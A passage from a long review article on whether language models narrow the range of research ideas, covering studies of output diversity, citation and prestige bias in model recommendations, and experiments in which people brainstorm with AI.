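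An experiment by Fortier and colleagues suggests that such examples mostly reinforce answers that are already common in a model's output. They fine-tuned a base model on about a thousand examples, including one metaphor for each topic. When that metaphor was already the model's most common one, its share rose to between 48% and 92%. When it was implausible, such as "time is a sandwich", the model did not learn it. They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. That seems too strong, since five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough for the model to learn it, and a teacher model's common phrases could easily appear more often than that.

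Repeated training on model output can also remove rare answers entirely. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulates this with simple statistical distributions, keeping only the outputs closest to a reference set in each round. The rarest component disappeared or nearly disappeared when new outputs replaced the old data, but only shrank when they were added to it. Companies that continue to train on human text are closer to the second case.

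However, training on model output does not always make a model conventional. DeepSeek V3-0324 and V3.2 come from the same base model, and both have model-written reasoning in their training history. In Parikh's census, V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in only 7 and was one of the most unusual models tested. A company's later training choices can evidently undo much of the convergence, intentionally or not.

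### Whether it helps to ask several companies' models

Asking another company's model probably helps only slightly more than asking the same one again. In eight attempts, GPT-6 Astra gave an average of about 1.6 different answers per category, and Claude Fable 5.1 about 1.4. The most common answer was usually the same across models, and the second most common often was too. For example, when models were asked for a condiment, 91% of the answers other than ketchup were mustard. Parikh concludes that a person who consults three assistants draws three samples from nearly the same distribution.

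The results for longer answers are a little more encouraging, because they suggest that the choice of model matters somewhat. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, answers from the least similar pairs of models had an average similarity of 0.71, about the same as answers that contain different ideas. Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each request and found that, on average, about 8 models had written them. That number would be 1 if each model had its own ideas, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the choice of model made no difference.

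Combining models also raises measured diversity. In the metaphor data from Schaeffer and colleagues, the embeddings of one model's answers varied along the equivalent of 17 equally important dimensions, while those of all fifteen models together varied along the equivalent of 44. However, the combined set was fifteen times as large, and a larger sample from a single model would also have varied more.

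How much a whole field narrows depends on how many favourite directions the models share. Suppose the three models in the opening example had three of their five favourite directions in common, and no others. Two researchers would then choose the same direction about 5.4% of the time, compared with 7.6% if the models were identical and 2.5% if they did not overlap. About 36 of the hundred researchers would still work on the three shared directions.

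## How research ideas from models compare with those of scientists

Asking a model to name a tree is a poor test of how it proposes research projects, because researchers usually tell the model their field and a proposal can vary far more than a one-word answer. But models also repeat themselves when they propose research. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, only about 200 of 4,000 ideas were distinct, and the share of new ones fell with each batch until further sampling added almost nothing. There is no matching set of 4,000 human ideas to compare this with, but several studies from 2026 compare models with scientists directly.

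### Ideas that start from the same papers

Tang and Yang made the largest comparison, with 219,655 ideas from five models. They grouped papers from 12 fields into 155 research areas, such as lithium-ion batteries and pancreatic cancer, by the earlier work they cite. For each idea, they gave a model the titles and abstracts of five related papers from one area and asked it to propose something new. In the simplest set-up, the model answered directly. In four others, an agent framework (a program that calls the model repeatedly) had it do further steps, such as criticizing its drafts, searching for more papers or ranking rival hypotheses in a tournament.

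Papers and proposals differ in format, so Tang and Yang had a language model extract the research question and method from each one, then computed embeddings of these extracts.

| Measure | Ideas from models | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance within a research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's frequent keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

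The first row uses an equal number of human papers from the same area. The other two use later human papers that cite at least one of the starting papers. The frequent keywords are the most common 10% in the field in the following year.

The first row is the most relevant to clustering. A 7.5% drop can reflect substantial crowding. In the earlier example of ten directions, mean pairwise distance falls by that much when the most popular direction grows from 10 researchers to about 35, which lowers the effective number of directions from 10 to 8. But the same drop could occur without any crowding if every idea moved slightly closer to all the others.

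Using several models did not close the gap. Ideas from two different models were 0.570 apart on average, still closer than two human papers. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports a similar result for 12 models that proposed hypotheses in response to scientific papers. Hypotheses from different models were almost as alike as repeated ones from the same model. Among Tang and Yang's models, GPT-5.4 produced the least varied ideas, at 0.518 compared with 0.585 for the corresponding human papers. Mathematics was the only one of the 12 fields in which the models' ideas were at least as varied as the papers.

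Only 10.5% of the ideas had a research question not found in the starting papers, while 90.4% had a new method. The new methods could still be similar. Tang and Yang give an example in which the model Gemma 4 was given five papers on machine learning for networks of connected items. It produced one proposal in each of the five set-ups, and four of them relied on polynomials, a technique from one of the starting papers. Two had similar names, PolyWalker and PolyWalk-LR.

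### How much of the gap comes from the design

The five starting papers probably explain some of the narrowing. An idea that draws on all five will tend to lie near their average, and averages of five papers vary less than individual papers do. The procedure would therefore make ideas more similar even if the model had no bias towards particular ideas. The starting papers also make the second row of the table hard to interpret, because a later human paper counts if it cites just one of the five, perhaps in passing, whereas the models were given all five. In a fairer test, scientists would read the same five abstracts and immediately propose an idea.

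Reviewers reject papers that resemble earlier ones too closely, so scientists' first ideas may be more alike than the papers they publish.

Another limitation is that four of the five models were small by current standards, with between 8 and 35 billion parameters. The fifth, GPT-5.4, made only 2,400 of the 232,800 attempts, all with starting papers from 2022. Its results are therefore weak evidence that larger models are narrower, though they give no sign that larger models are broader.

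The low coverage of next year's keywords shows that the models' ideas matched the topics that became popular less well than the later papers did, which is not really evidence of narrowing. If the worry is that researchers will crowd into the same topics, missing the next popular ones could even be an advantage.

Tang and Yang also estimate that the models' ideas would have less impact than the human papers, though GPT-5.4's ideas scored about as well. They based these estimates on the citations of the 20 most similar human papers. When they tested this method on papers with known citations, the correlation between the estimated and real figures was only 0.155.

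These problems mostly exaggerate the gap, but *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* points out that embeddings could also hide part of it by missing shared methods. The study makes it likely that models given the same few papers propose a somewhat narrower range of ideas than scientists publish. It does not show how much narrower the models' range would be than that of ideas scientists brainstorm themselves.

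### A preference for connecting things

Ideas about different topics can also be alike in kind. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) looked for this in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, using 11,683 papers from three leading machine learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, a language model picked out four to eight earlier works that probably led to it. Nine models then read the titles and abstracts of those works and proposed an idea, and the researchers compared it with the real paper's idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, also sorted all the ideas into seven kinds of motivation and seven kinds of method. Its labels agreed well with those of two of the researchers on a sample of 150 papers.

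Scientists were motivated by connecting separate literatures, methods or bodies of evidence in 12.1% of the papers, compared with 47.1–64.2% of the models' ideas, depending on the model. Only 5.1% of the human ideas worked mainly by combining or unifying existing approaches, compared with 22.5–38.7% for the models. The effective number of kinds of motivation, out of a possible seven, was 6.1 for the papers and 2.9–4.4 for the models. The gap was smaller for methods, at 6.0 for the papers and 4.1–5.5 for the models.

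The models still preferred ideas that connect papers when Chen and colleagues reworded the prompt, so the original instruction to look for research gaps across the papers probably doesn't explain the preference. When the researchers gave two models summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts, both models' ideas became less like the scientists'. But a model may tend to connect papers whenever a prompt supplies several at once, so a researcher who only describes a problem might get a different mix of ideas.

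Researchers who share a preference for connecting things can still work in different directions. One proposal might connect climate models with satellite data, and another might connect two theories of memory. Comparing answers to the same prompt gives more direct evidence of overlap. Given the same earlier works, ideas from a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model had an average cosine similarity of 0.83. The human idea had a similarity of 0.72 to the Qwen idea and 0.78 to the DeepSeek one. Some of this difference may come from writing style, but the difference fits the overlap that Tang and Yang found.

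### Proposals and the following year's papers

Zhong and colleagues built IdeaTaste to compare models' proposals with what a research community does next. They gave six models access to the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science: machine learning systems, code generation, automated research, and world models (programs that predict how an environment will change). Each model wrote sets of 300 proposals, which the team compared with papers from January to August 2026. Including some larger sets, the study covers more than 90,000 proposals.

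To measure diversity, a language model split each idea into its problem, motivation, approach, plan and type of contribution. Another model checked which of these parts also appeared in the most similar ideas from the same set. The diversity score is 100 minus the percentage of parts that matched, with more weight on parts that rarely match. For ideas about machine learning systems, the human papers scored 85.0, and the table shows the scores of five of the models.

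| Model | No assigned topic | Assigned topic and access to earlier proposals |
|---|---|---|
| K2 Horizon | 48.6 | 84.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 34.9 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.1 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31.9 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 16.9 | 53.3 |

When agents weren't assigned topics, their proposals were far more alike than the human papers. Assigning each agent a topic produced most of the improvement, raising K2 Horizon's score to 82.8, and access to the other agents' proposals added less than two points. The scores probably overstate how varied the proposals were relative to the papers, because each proposal was compared with only 299 others, while each paper was compared with more than 5,000. So although K2 Horizon scored close to the human papers, this doesn't show that its proposals were equally varied.

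Counting tasks gives a similar result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash in automated research, this time with equal numbers of proposals and human papers. The papers covered 200 different tasks. The proposals covered 36 when the model had no assigned topics, and 192 when it had assigned topics and could see earlier proposals. In the second case, the proposals also contained more combinations of task and method than the papers did (3,441 compared with 2,871). Showing the model which tasks and methods were already popular only raised the number of tasks from 36 to 39.

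So the clustering depends heavily on what the user supplies. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) reports a small pilot in which a model wrote research directions for 24 individual researchers. Only two of the 276 possible pairs of researchers (0.7%) received matching ideas, compared with 7.6% in the opening example. The matching ideas were all about measuring uncertainty in the analysis of clinical images. However, the researchers in each pair already worked in the same sub-area, where overlap matters most, and the pilot did not measure how often such researchers would have chosen the same direction without a model.

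The proposals in IdeaTaste rarely matched what scientists went on to publish. On average, they matched the ideas in the 2026 papers only 18% as well as those papers matched one another. This difference could add useful diversity if the models had found promising directions that scientists were neglecting. To test this, Zhong and colleagues asked eleven reviewers to rate 192 proposals and papers without telling them which were which. Proposals with no human counterpart scored 47 out of 100 for expected success, against 72 for papers with no counterpart among the proposals. Most of the unusual proposals therefore seem to have been weaker ideas. However, the reviewers suspected AI in 86% of their reviews of the proposals, which may have lowered their ratings.

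### Choices of method

The evidence is quite different when people supply the question and the model only chooses how to answer it. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, study whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 teams of researchers had already studied with the same data. Each agent carried out the whole analysis 20 times without human help. Alizadeh and colleagues compared the results with those of 20 randomly chosen human teams.

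Claude Code ran 1,058 regressions, about three times as many as the human teams (342) or Codex (359). To measure how much the regressions differed, Alizadeh and colleagues recorded 174 possible choices for each one, such as which countries to include. For every pair of regressions, they divided the number of choices that appeared in both by the number that appeared in at least one. A value of 1 means the two are identical on these choices. The median was about 0.45 both for pairs of human regressions and for pairs from Claude Code. So Claude Code's regressions were about as varied as those of independent teams, even though every run started from the same prompt. Its estimates were also mostly in line with the human teams' estimates.

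Regressions from Claude Code were typically less similar to human regressions (0.38) than human regressions were to each other, so the agent was adding combinations of choices that the teams had not tried. This is a counterexample to the idea that using the same model makes research more uniform.

Codex's regressions were much more alike than the human ones, with a median similarity of 0.70. Alizadeh and colleagues describe Codex as matching human diversity, but this is true mainly of the number of regressions. Both agents also chose from a narrower range of countries than the human teams did. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, compared with 10% of Claude Code's runs and 5% of Codex's. Claude Code also ran many checks within each analysis, so the variety of its regressions does not guarantee that 20 users would get 20 different main analyses.

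Other studies also found that agents disagree. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), agents with different models and prompts analysed three datasets, and separate runs often reached opposite conclusions about the same hypothesis. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports that agents did not settle on a single best analysis and mostly varied the same choices that human researchers vary. They did converge somewhat, apparently because they imitated examples of good papers. Results were more mixed in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026). When agents were asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, their conclusions clustered around a moderate yes and a weak no, while human analysts' conclusions were spread more evenly.

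Methods are part of a research direction, so variety in methods is evidence against the first premise. But in all these studies, people had already chosen the question and the data. If researchers mainly ask models how to test their own hypotheses, there may be little narrowing. The evidence for clustering is stronger when the model also chooses what to study.

### Whether stronger models would be more varied

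If most of these studies used weak models, they may understate how varied the ideas of better models will be. Better models do seem to have better ideas. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), hypotheses from stronger models were more specific and predicted new data more accurately. A weak model might suggest that emotional language is persuasive, while the stronger model o3 suggested that a counterargument works better if it acknowledges the other person's emotions before turning to logic. Specific hypotheses have more room to differ from one another, but they could still all be about persuasion and emotion.

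The evidence on variety is mixed. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most varied motivations of the nine models. But in all three model families that were tested in two sizes, the larger model had less varied motivations than the smaller one. Letting a model reason before answering also reduced variety in both cases tested. For one small Qwen model, it raised the share of ideas about connecting things from 50% to 71%. *Mechanist* (2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, to generate sets of 140 hypotheses, including one set on making language models safer. Diversity still levelled off as the sets grew, although a database of scientific knowledge delayed this.

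Mathematics provides the best evidence that strong models can be original. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture states roughly that a certain problem of satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation would do (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, wrote on her husband's blog that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", meaning a way of encoding information unlike those specialists knew (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the proof came from an unreleased OpenAI model, so probably none of the diversity studies tested it.

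The proof shows that models can do more than recombine familiar methods, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a hundred researchers who asked the same model for a project would get different answers. Ideas can be original, meaning far from earlier work, without being diverse, meaning different from one another. If the model suggested the same new code to all hundred researchers, each would have a highly original idea, but the field would have only one new direction.

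People had also chosen the problem. Most of the other results Aaronson lists answer questions researchers had posed years earlier, including one that he posed himself in 2007. A program can check a formal proof, so a model can try many strange approaches and keep whichever works. A researcher choosing among project ideas has no such test and may well prefer the one that sounds most familiar. To find out whether the strongest models are more varied, someone would have to ask them for research directions many times, ask comparable scientists the same question, and count the distinct answers from each group.

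## Popularity and citation bias in what models recommend

If models mostly recommend well-known work, many researchers will get the same suggestions. Popularity bias is a tendency to recommend such work more often than its merit, or its share of the literature, warrants. Most of the evidence concerns papers rather than research directions, because papers have public citation counts.

### How a model comes to favour famous papers

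A paper with thousands of citations appears in thousands of reference lists, as well as in lecture notes and blog posts. A model trained on public text therefore encounters that paper's title far more often than an obscure paper's, and learns it better. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested this by asking GPT-4.1, without search access, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 answers, 15 were correct in every detail, 68 were real papers with some wrong details, and 17 were papers that do not exist.

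Among the real papers, the accuracy of the details rose with the logarithm of the citation count (a correlation of 0.75). The rise reached its midpoint at about 90 citations, and above about 1,250 the model usually reproduced the whole record almost perfectly. It learned titles and first authors before co-authors and journals. The sample is small, and citation counts are only a proxy for how often a paper appears in the training text. Still, the result fits the explanation that a model working from memory recommends famous papers because it can recall them.

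A model that chooses papers from a list of search results doesn't need to remember them. But if the list shows each paper's authors, venue (the journal or conference) and citation count, the model can rely on these instead of judging the content.

### References from memory

Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, compared references generated by GPT-4o with those chosen by scientists. They gave the model the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of 10,000 papers from many fields, and asked for as many references as each paper had. About 43% of the 274,951 references it generated matched a real publication. Of these, about 90% were among the 10% most cited papers of their field and year, and over 60% were among the top 1%. The share from the top 1% was less than half as large in the scientists'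 lists.

The invented references could have distorted this comparison. If GPT-4o makes more mistakes when recalling obscure papers, the references that turn out to be real will be unusually famous. So for each paper, Algaba and colleagues also compared the model's real references with an equal number of the most cited human references. The model's references still had more citations.

GPT-4o may have seen some of the 10,000 papers in training, but it did not simply copy their reference lists, since only 9% of the real references it generated appeared in the corresponding paper's list. An earlier study from the same group, *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, avoided this possible overlap by using papers published after GPT-4's training data ended.

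Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, audited references from ten models in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The models gave 69,557 references, of which 40,529 were real. The median real reference had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, whereas the median paper in these fields has 50 to 100. This gap overstates the bias, because the prompts asked for "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" work, and scientists given the same request would also have named famous papers.

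The differences between models are more informative, because all ten got the same prompts.

| Model | Invented references | Median citations of real references |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 743 |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 1,036 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 743 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 362 |

OpenAI's newer model invented fewer references and named more famous papers, while Anthropic's newer model did the opposite. A model can avoid mistakes by giving only papers it has learned very well, and GPT-5-mini did give fewer than half as many references as GPT-4o-mini. Naser also found that 96% of the references given by at least three models were real, compared with 17% of those given by only one, and recommends using agreement between models as a check. This check works well against invented references, but it probably also removes many real, obscure papers that only one model gives.

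Liu, Chen and colleagues compared models' choices with human ones more closely in *Citing Less Critically* (2026). They removed the sentences containing citations from 1,746 papers presented at language-processing conferences in 2025, and asked six models to write each missing sentence with the same number of references. The models' references had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the human ones, and GPT-5.1's had 3.6 times as many. Some of this gap was unavoidable because the papers appeared after the models' training data ended, so the newest work, which has had little time to collect citations, was missing from it.

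The models also cited less critically. Scientists used 19% of their citations to contrast their work with a rival method or a conflicting finding, compared with 11–17% for the models. When the original sentence was critical, the model's version was also critical 35–51% of the time. Scientists tend to pick newer and less famous papers for such contrasts, and the models' bias toward popular work was strongest in these citations. A researcher who relies on a model for background reading could therefore miss less established alternatives to the main approach.

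### Recommendation with search

Many current assistants search the literature before they answer. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) describes a typical system, in which a model reads a draft paper and writes keyword queries for a scholarly search engine. The system then follows citation links from the initial results to other papers and ranks them all. It found about ten times as much of the relevant literature as a plain keyword search, so search can bring up papers that a model would never recall.

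Popularity bias can still enter at several points. The model may write its queries in the vocabulary of the dominant approach, and the search engine may rank papers by citations. Following references also favours famous papers, even if no one intends it, because ten times as many papers cite a paper with 1,000 citations as cite one with 100. The final ranking may depend on signs of status.

Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, isolated this last step. They asked eight models 250 questions on 25 computer science topics. Each question came with ten papers, and the model had to recommend one. Each listing gave the paper's title, abstract, venue and citation count, along with its authors' affiliations and h-indices (a score based on how many well-cited papers someone has written). The researchers then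 swapped everything except the titles and abstracts between high-status and low-status papers.

The swap changed 39.2% of the recommendations. The range was 22–27% for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and 33–63% for five small open models. Random variation between a model's answers probably explains some of these changes, but not why high-status papers in particular were recommended less often. These papers made up 30% of the candidates and received 52.1% of the recommendations with their real details, but 32.5% after the swap.

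A second manipulation had a weaker effect. When Jinadu and colleagues inflated the details of mid-ranking papers, 21.7% of the recommendations changed. But models chose the inflated papers 27.1% of the time, barely more than the 25.6% expected by chance, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often than chance. So the details affect which papers models recommend, but the strongest models do not simply pick the paper that looks most prestigious.

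With instructions to ignore prestige and judge only the abstract, the models still changed 31.4% of their recommendations after the swap, down from 44.2%. The share of explanations that mentioned prestige fell much further, from 31.6% to 7.6%, so a user cannot reliably detect the bias by reading the model's reasons. On the alignment of language models, one of the 25 topics, the swap changed 27.3% of the recommendations, the second-lowest share of any topic.

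### Gender, country and social circle

Models don't strengthen every human bias. *Who Gets Recommended?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked three models to name 50 important scholars in each of four areas of AI. The models' lists did not differ significantly from a reference list in gender, race or country, and included slightly more people from developing countries.

The results for gender are less reassuring when the model chooses from a list. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) put invented male or female author names on the real references of 660 papers and asked four models to select the most relevant ones. GPT-4o favoured male names when one gender outnumbered the other, but not when the list was balanced. The two Claude models mostly favoured whichever gender was more common. All four models are now old, and the patterns were inconsistent enough that newer models could easily behave differently.

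Models also seem less likely than scientists to cite work from a researcher's own circle. Liu and colleagues counted the co-authorship steps between each paper's authors and the people cited, and found that models chose more distant authors than scientists did. Algaba and colleagues found fewer self-citations in GPT-4o's references than in scientists' own. A model could therefore introduce someone to unfamiliar research groups while still recommending the same famous papers to everyone.

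### Whether known papers mean known directions

Models that favour famous papers need not favour popular research directions. A project on a neglected problem may cite well-known methods, and a famous paper may belong to a direction that few people still pursue. Tian and colleagues compared models' lists of important papers with reference lists. The models' lists covered only part of the range of topics in the reference lists and often missed work that connects AI with other disciplines, such as sociology. However, Tian and colleagues had compiled the reference lists partly by citation count, so the comparison cannot show whether the models favour popular topics.

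*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a direct test by hiding how popular each paper was. The study used 120 real papers on knowledge distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one), each with between 50 and 500 citations. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote short reviews and opinion pieces, choosing up to ten references for each piece from a random selection of 30 papers. The models saw each paper's real title and abstract with invented authors and a random year, but no venue or citation count.

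The twelve most popular papers received 23–30% of each model's citations, compared with 15.6% expected by random choice. The models also had similar preferences, with an average correlation of 0.65 between pairs. They favoured papers on core methods and theory over applications such as 3D object detection. Rewriting all the titles and abstracts barely changed GPT-5 mini's preferences, so they depended on the papers' content rather than the exact wording. The model may still have learned from real citations which kinds of papers people cite, a question Alemohammad and colleagues leave open.

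Combining models helped only a little. The best mixture still had about 55% of the average model's excess overlap between reference lists, compared with 60% for the least concentrated model alone.

Eight human experts showed no such preference. Their twelve most popular papers received 18.9% of the citations, almost exactly what random choice would produce for the smaller set of tasks they completed. However, one expert did 41 of the 53 tasks, and careless choices would also look unbiased.

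This is good evidence that models share a preference for certain kinds of work even when they have no information about its popularity, but it is weaker evidence about brainstorming. It is reasonable for a short review of knowledge distillation to focus on core methods, and someone who cites a method paper might still propose an application. Models' low coverage of the next year's keywords in Tang and Yang's study is also hard to reconcile with a strong bias towards popular topics. The bias towards known papers is therefore well established when models give references from memory, but a bias towards known research directions is only plausible.

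Famous papers could still narrow the range of research directions indirectly, because AI agents that start from the same papers will probably propose more similar projects than agents that start from different ones.

### The feedback loop

Well-known scientists and papers attract more attention partly because they are well known. The sociologist Robert Merton named this the Matthew effect in 1968, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. Models could strengthen this effect if researchers follow their recommendations and the resulting papers become training text or raise the citation counts that search engines use.

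To see how such a loop could develop, suppose that direction k has a share sₖ of a field's researchers. Next year its share is

sₖ′ = sₖ^γ / Σ sⱼ^γ,

where the sum covers all directions. This is the same calculation as the sharpening of a model's answers, repeated every year. If γ is 1, nothing changes. If γ is 1.2, three directions with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% develop as follows.

| Years | Largest direction | Middle direction | Smallest direction | Effective number |
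|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 53% | 29% | 18% | 2.7 |
| 5 | 72% | 20% | 7% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 96% | 4% | 0.3% | 1.2 |

The change in the first year is small enough to be mistaken for ordinary fluctuation, but after ten years almost everyone works on the same direction. The value of 1.2 is an illustration and cannot be derived from the citation studies, because a model that names papers with 3.6 times as many citations does not necessarily lead researchers to larger directions.

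The loop also depends on people acting on the recommendations, and publication records do not show that scientists who write with models are more likely to cite famous work.

Researchers who choose independently can stop the process. If only a quarter of the field follows the formula each year and the rest always divide themselves 50%, 30% and 20% by their own judgment, the shares settle at about 51%, 30% and 19%. If the rest instead copy the field's current shares, they only slow the process, and the largest direction still takes over eventually. Avoiding crowded topics can even reverse the process. With γ at 0.8, the shares become 47%, 31% and 22% after one year.

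Good results can also overcome popularity. If a direction's weight is multiplied by how promising it looks, the direction with 20% needs to look 2.5^0.2, or about 1.2, times as promising as the one with 50% to keep pace with it. A direction with only 5% would need to look about 1.6 times as promising. Small directions are therefore at a disadvantage, but a clear success could still rescue one if enough people remain in it to produce that success.

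Giving every paper an equal chance of being seen would break one link in the loop without removing the models' preferences. Alemohammad and colleagues ran their experiment for twelve rounds with eight of the models, adding the models' own reviews to the pool each round and always showing the models random selections from it. Each model still favoured some papers over others, but agreement between models was much lower for the newly written papers (a correlation of 0.20) than for the original ones (0.68).

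## Experiments in which people brainstorm with a model

Language models' preferences can narrow a field only if people act on the models' suggestions. To test whether people do, experimenters randomly assign them to brainstorm with or without a model, then compare the two groups' ideas. Random assignment makes it unlikely that a difference between the groups reflects who enjoys using AI.

### Story ideas from GPT-4

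In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. 95 worked alone, 100 could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and 98 could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories for novelty and usefulness, meaning whether a story suited its readers and could become a published book. The raters did not know that GPT-4 had helped some of the writers.

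Among the writers who could ask GPT-4 for ideas, 88% asked for at least one. Doshi and Hauser measured similarity by comparing each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. They also compared each story with the first idea its writer had received or, if the writer had received none, with an idea on the same topic that GPT-4 had given someone else. The table shows the average change compared with people who worked alone, with cosine similarities multiplied by 100.

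| | One idea available | Up to five ideas available |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty rating | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness rating | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories | +0.87 | +0.72 |
| Similarity to GPT-4's idea | +4.29 | +4.11 |

The last row is evidence that the writers followed the particular idea they saw, at least to some extent, because a shared topic cannot explain the result. Their stories also became slightly more alike. Similarity scores rose by 0.87 points, about a tenth of the 8.1-point gap between the most and least typical stories by people who worked alone. Giving writers a choice of up to five ideas improved the ratings further but made little difference to the similarity.

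MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* also reports better individual work but less collective diversity in experiments with humorous captions and collaborative storytelling. The effect may depend on how people use the model, since a follow-up, *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), suggests that giving it different personas reduces the loss of diversity.

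### The same idea from separate users

People who brainstorm with the same model sometimes give obviously similar answers. The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* summarizes five experiments by Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025), including one in which people invented a toy that used a brick and a fan. Nine people who used ChatGPT gave their toy the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle", independently of one another. In the ChatGPT group, 94% of the ideas shared concepts with others, while the ideas of people who worked without ChatGPT were all unique.

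The task might explain why many of the toys involved wind, but not why nine people chose the same name. The name almost certainly came from ChatGPT, so these people took at least part of its suggestion word for word. The toy was probably an extreme case. Across the five experiments, ChatGPT significantly reduced diversity in 37 of 45 statistical comparisons. The effect is therefore common in tasks like these, but the count doesn't show how large the effect is, and comparisons within one experiment are not independent.

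*Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) compared ChatGPT with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with short prompts for artists who are stuck, in a study with 36 participants. Different people's ideas were more alike with ChatGPT than with the cards, but each person's own ideas were no less varied. Since participants had help in both cases, the difference must come from the kind of help.

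This pattern could arise because a chatbot can use its earlier answers in a conversation to avoid repeating itself, but normally has no access to its answers to other users. A researcher who asks for ten project ideas may therefore get ten different ones, while a colleague who makes the same request gets a list similar to the first.

### An experiment in which AI increased diversity

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn et al., 2025) found the opposite effect. Its 844 volunteers, about 40% of whom came through a newsletter for creative professionals, thought of creative uses for everyday objects such as a tire or a shoe. Before answering, each person ranked example ideas. In the control condition, these were the six most recent ideas from earlier participants in the same condition. In the other conditions, the examples included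 a few or many ideas from ChatGPT, with or without a label. Each chain of participants ended after 20 people, and a new one began.

Ashkinaze and colleagues measured diversity by the median cosine distance between pairs of ideas. They report differences as Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a value from one group exceeds a value from the other, minus the probability of the reverse. Diversity was higher with many AI examples than in the control condition. The delta was 0.31 when the examples had labels and 0.26 when they did not. If there are no ties, 0.31 means that a value from the AI group exceeds one from the control group about 65% of the time. A few AI examples had little or no effect on diversity. The AI examples did not make individual ideas detectably more original.

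The result probably reflects the control condition, in which participants saw one another's ideas and their answers became more alike as the chains went on. The distance between ideas fell by about 0.004 with each participant, or roughly 0.07 over a chain of 20. There was no such decline when participants saw many AI examples. In the experiment with stories, people without AI worked alone and could not copy one another, so GPT-4 introduced a common influence. Ashkinaze's volunteers were already influenced by one another's ideas, and ChatGPT added ideas from outside the group.

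The volunteers also saw ChatGPT's ideas in a list rather than talking to it, and their instructions were to come up with something unusual of their own. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that such passive exposure may increase diversity even if active use reduces it.

It is debatable which design is closer to a research field. Scientists read the same papers and attend the same conferences, so people working alone are an unrealistic baseline, and a model could well lead researchers away from fashionable ideas they picked up from each other. But researchers can draw on thousands of papers rather than the last six ideas, so they have less reason to converge. Someone who asks a chatbot for a project also gets the model's most common suggestions without a list of human alternatives next to them.

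### The average effect

Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, combined the results of earlier experiments in a meta-analysis. They express each effect as Hedges' g, which is

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s.

M₁ and M₂ are the average scores with and without AI, s is the standard deviation of the scores within the groups, and J is a correction for small samples, usually just below 1. Dividing by s makes it possible to average results from experiments that used different scales.

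For the diversity of people's ideas, g was −0.86, and for the creativity of individual ideas, it was 0.27. If the scores with and without AI follow bell curves of the same width, the average diversity score with AI is lower than about 80% of the diversity scores without it, and the average creativity score with AI is higher than about 61% of the creativity scores without it.

The meta-analysis covers 28 studies with 8,214 participants, but the diversity result comes from only six experiments in four of those studies, with 1,017 participants. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.33 to −0.40, and the results varied widely between experiments. One of the four studies, on short stories by humans and language models, appears to compare people with models rather than people with and without a model's help. The average doesn't depend on that study. When Holzner and colleagues left out each experiment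 in turn, g stayed between −0.66 and −0.95.

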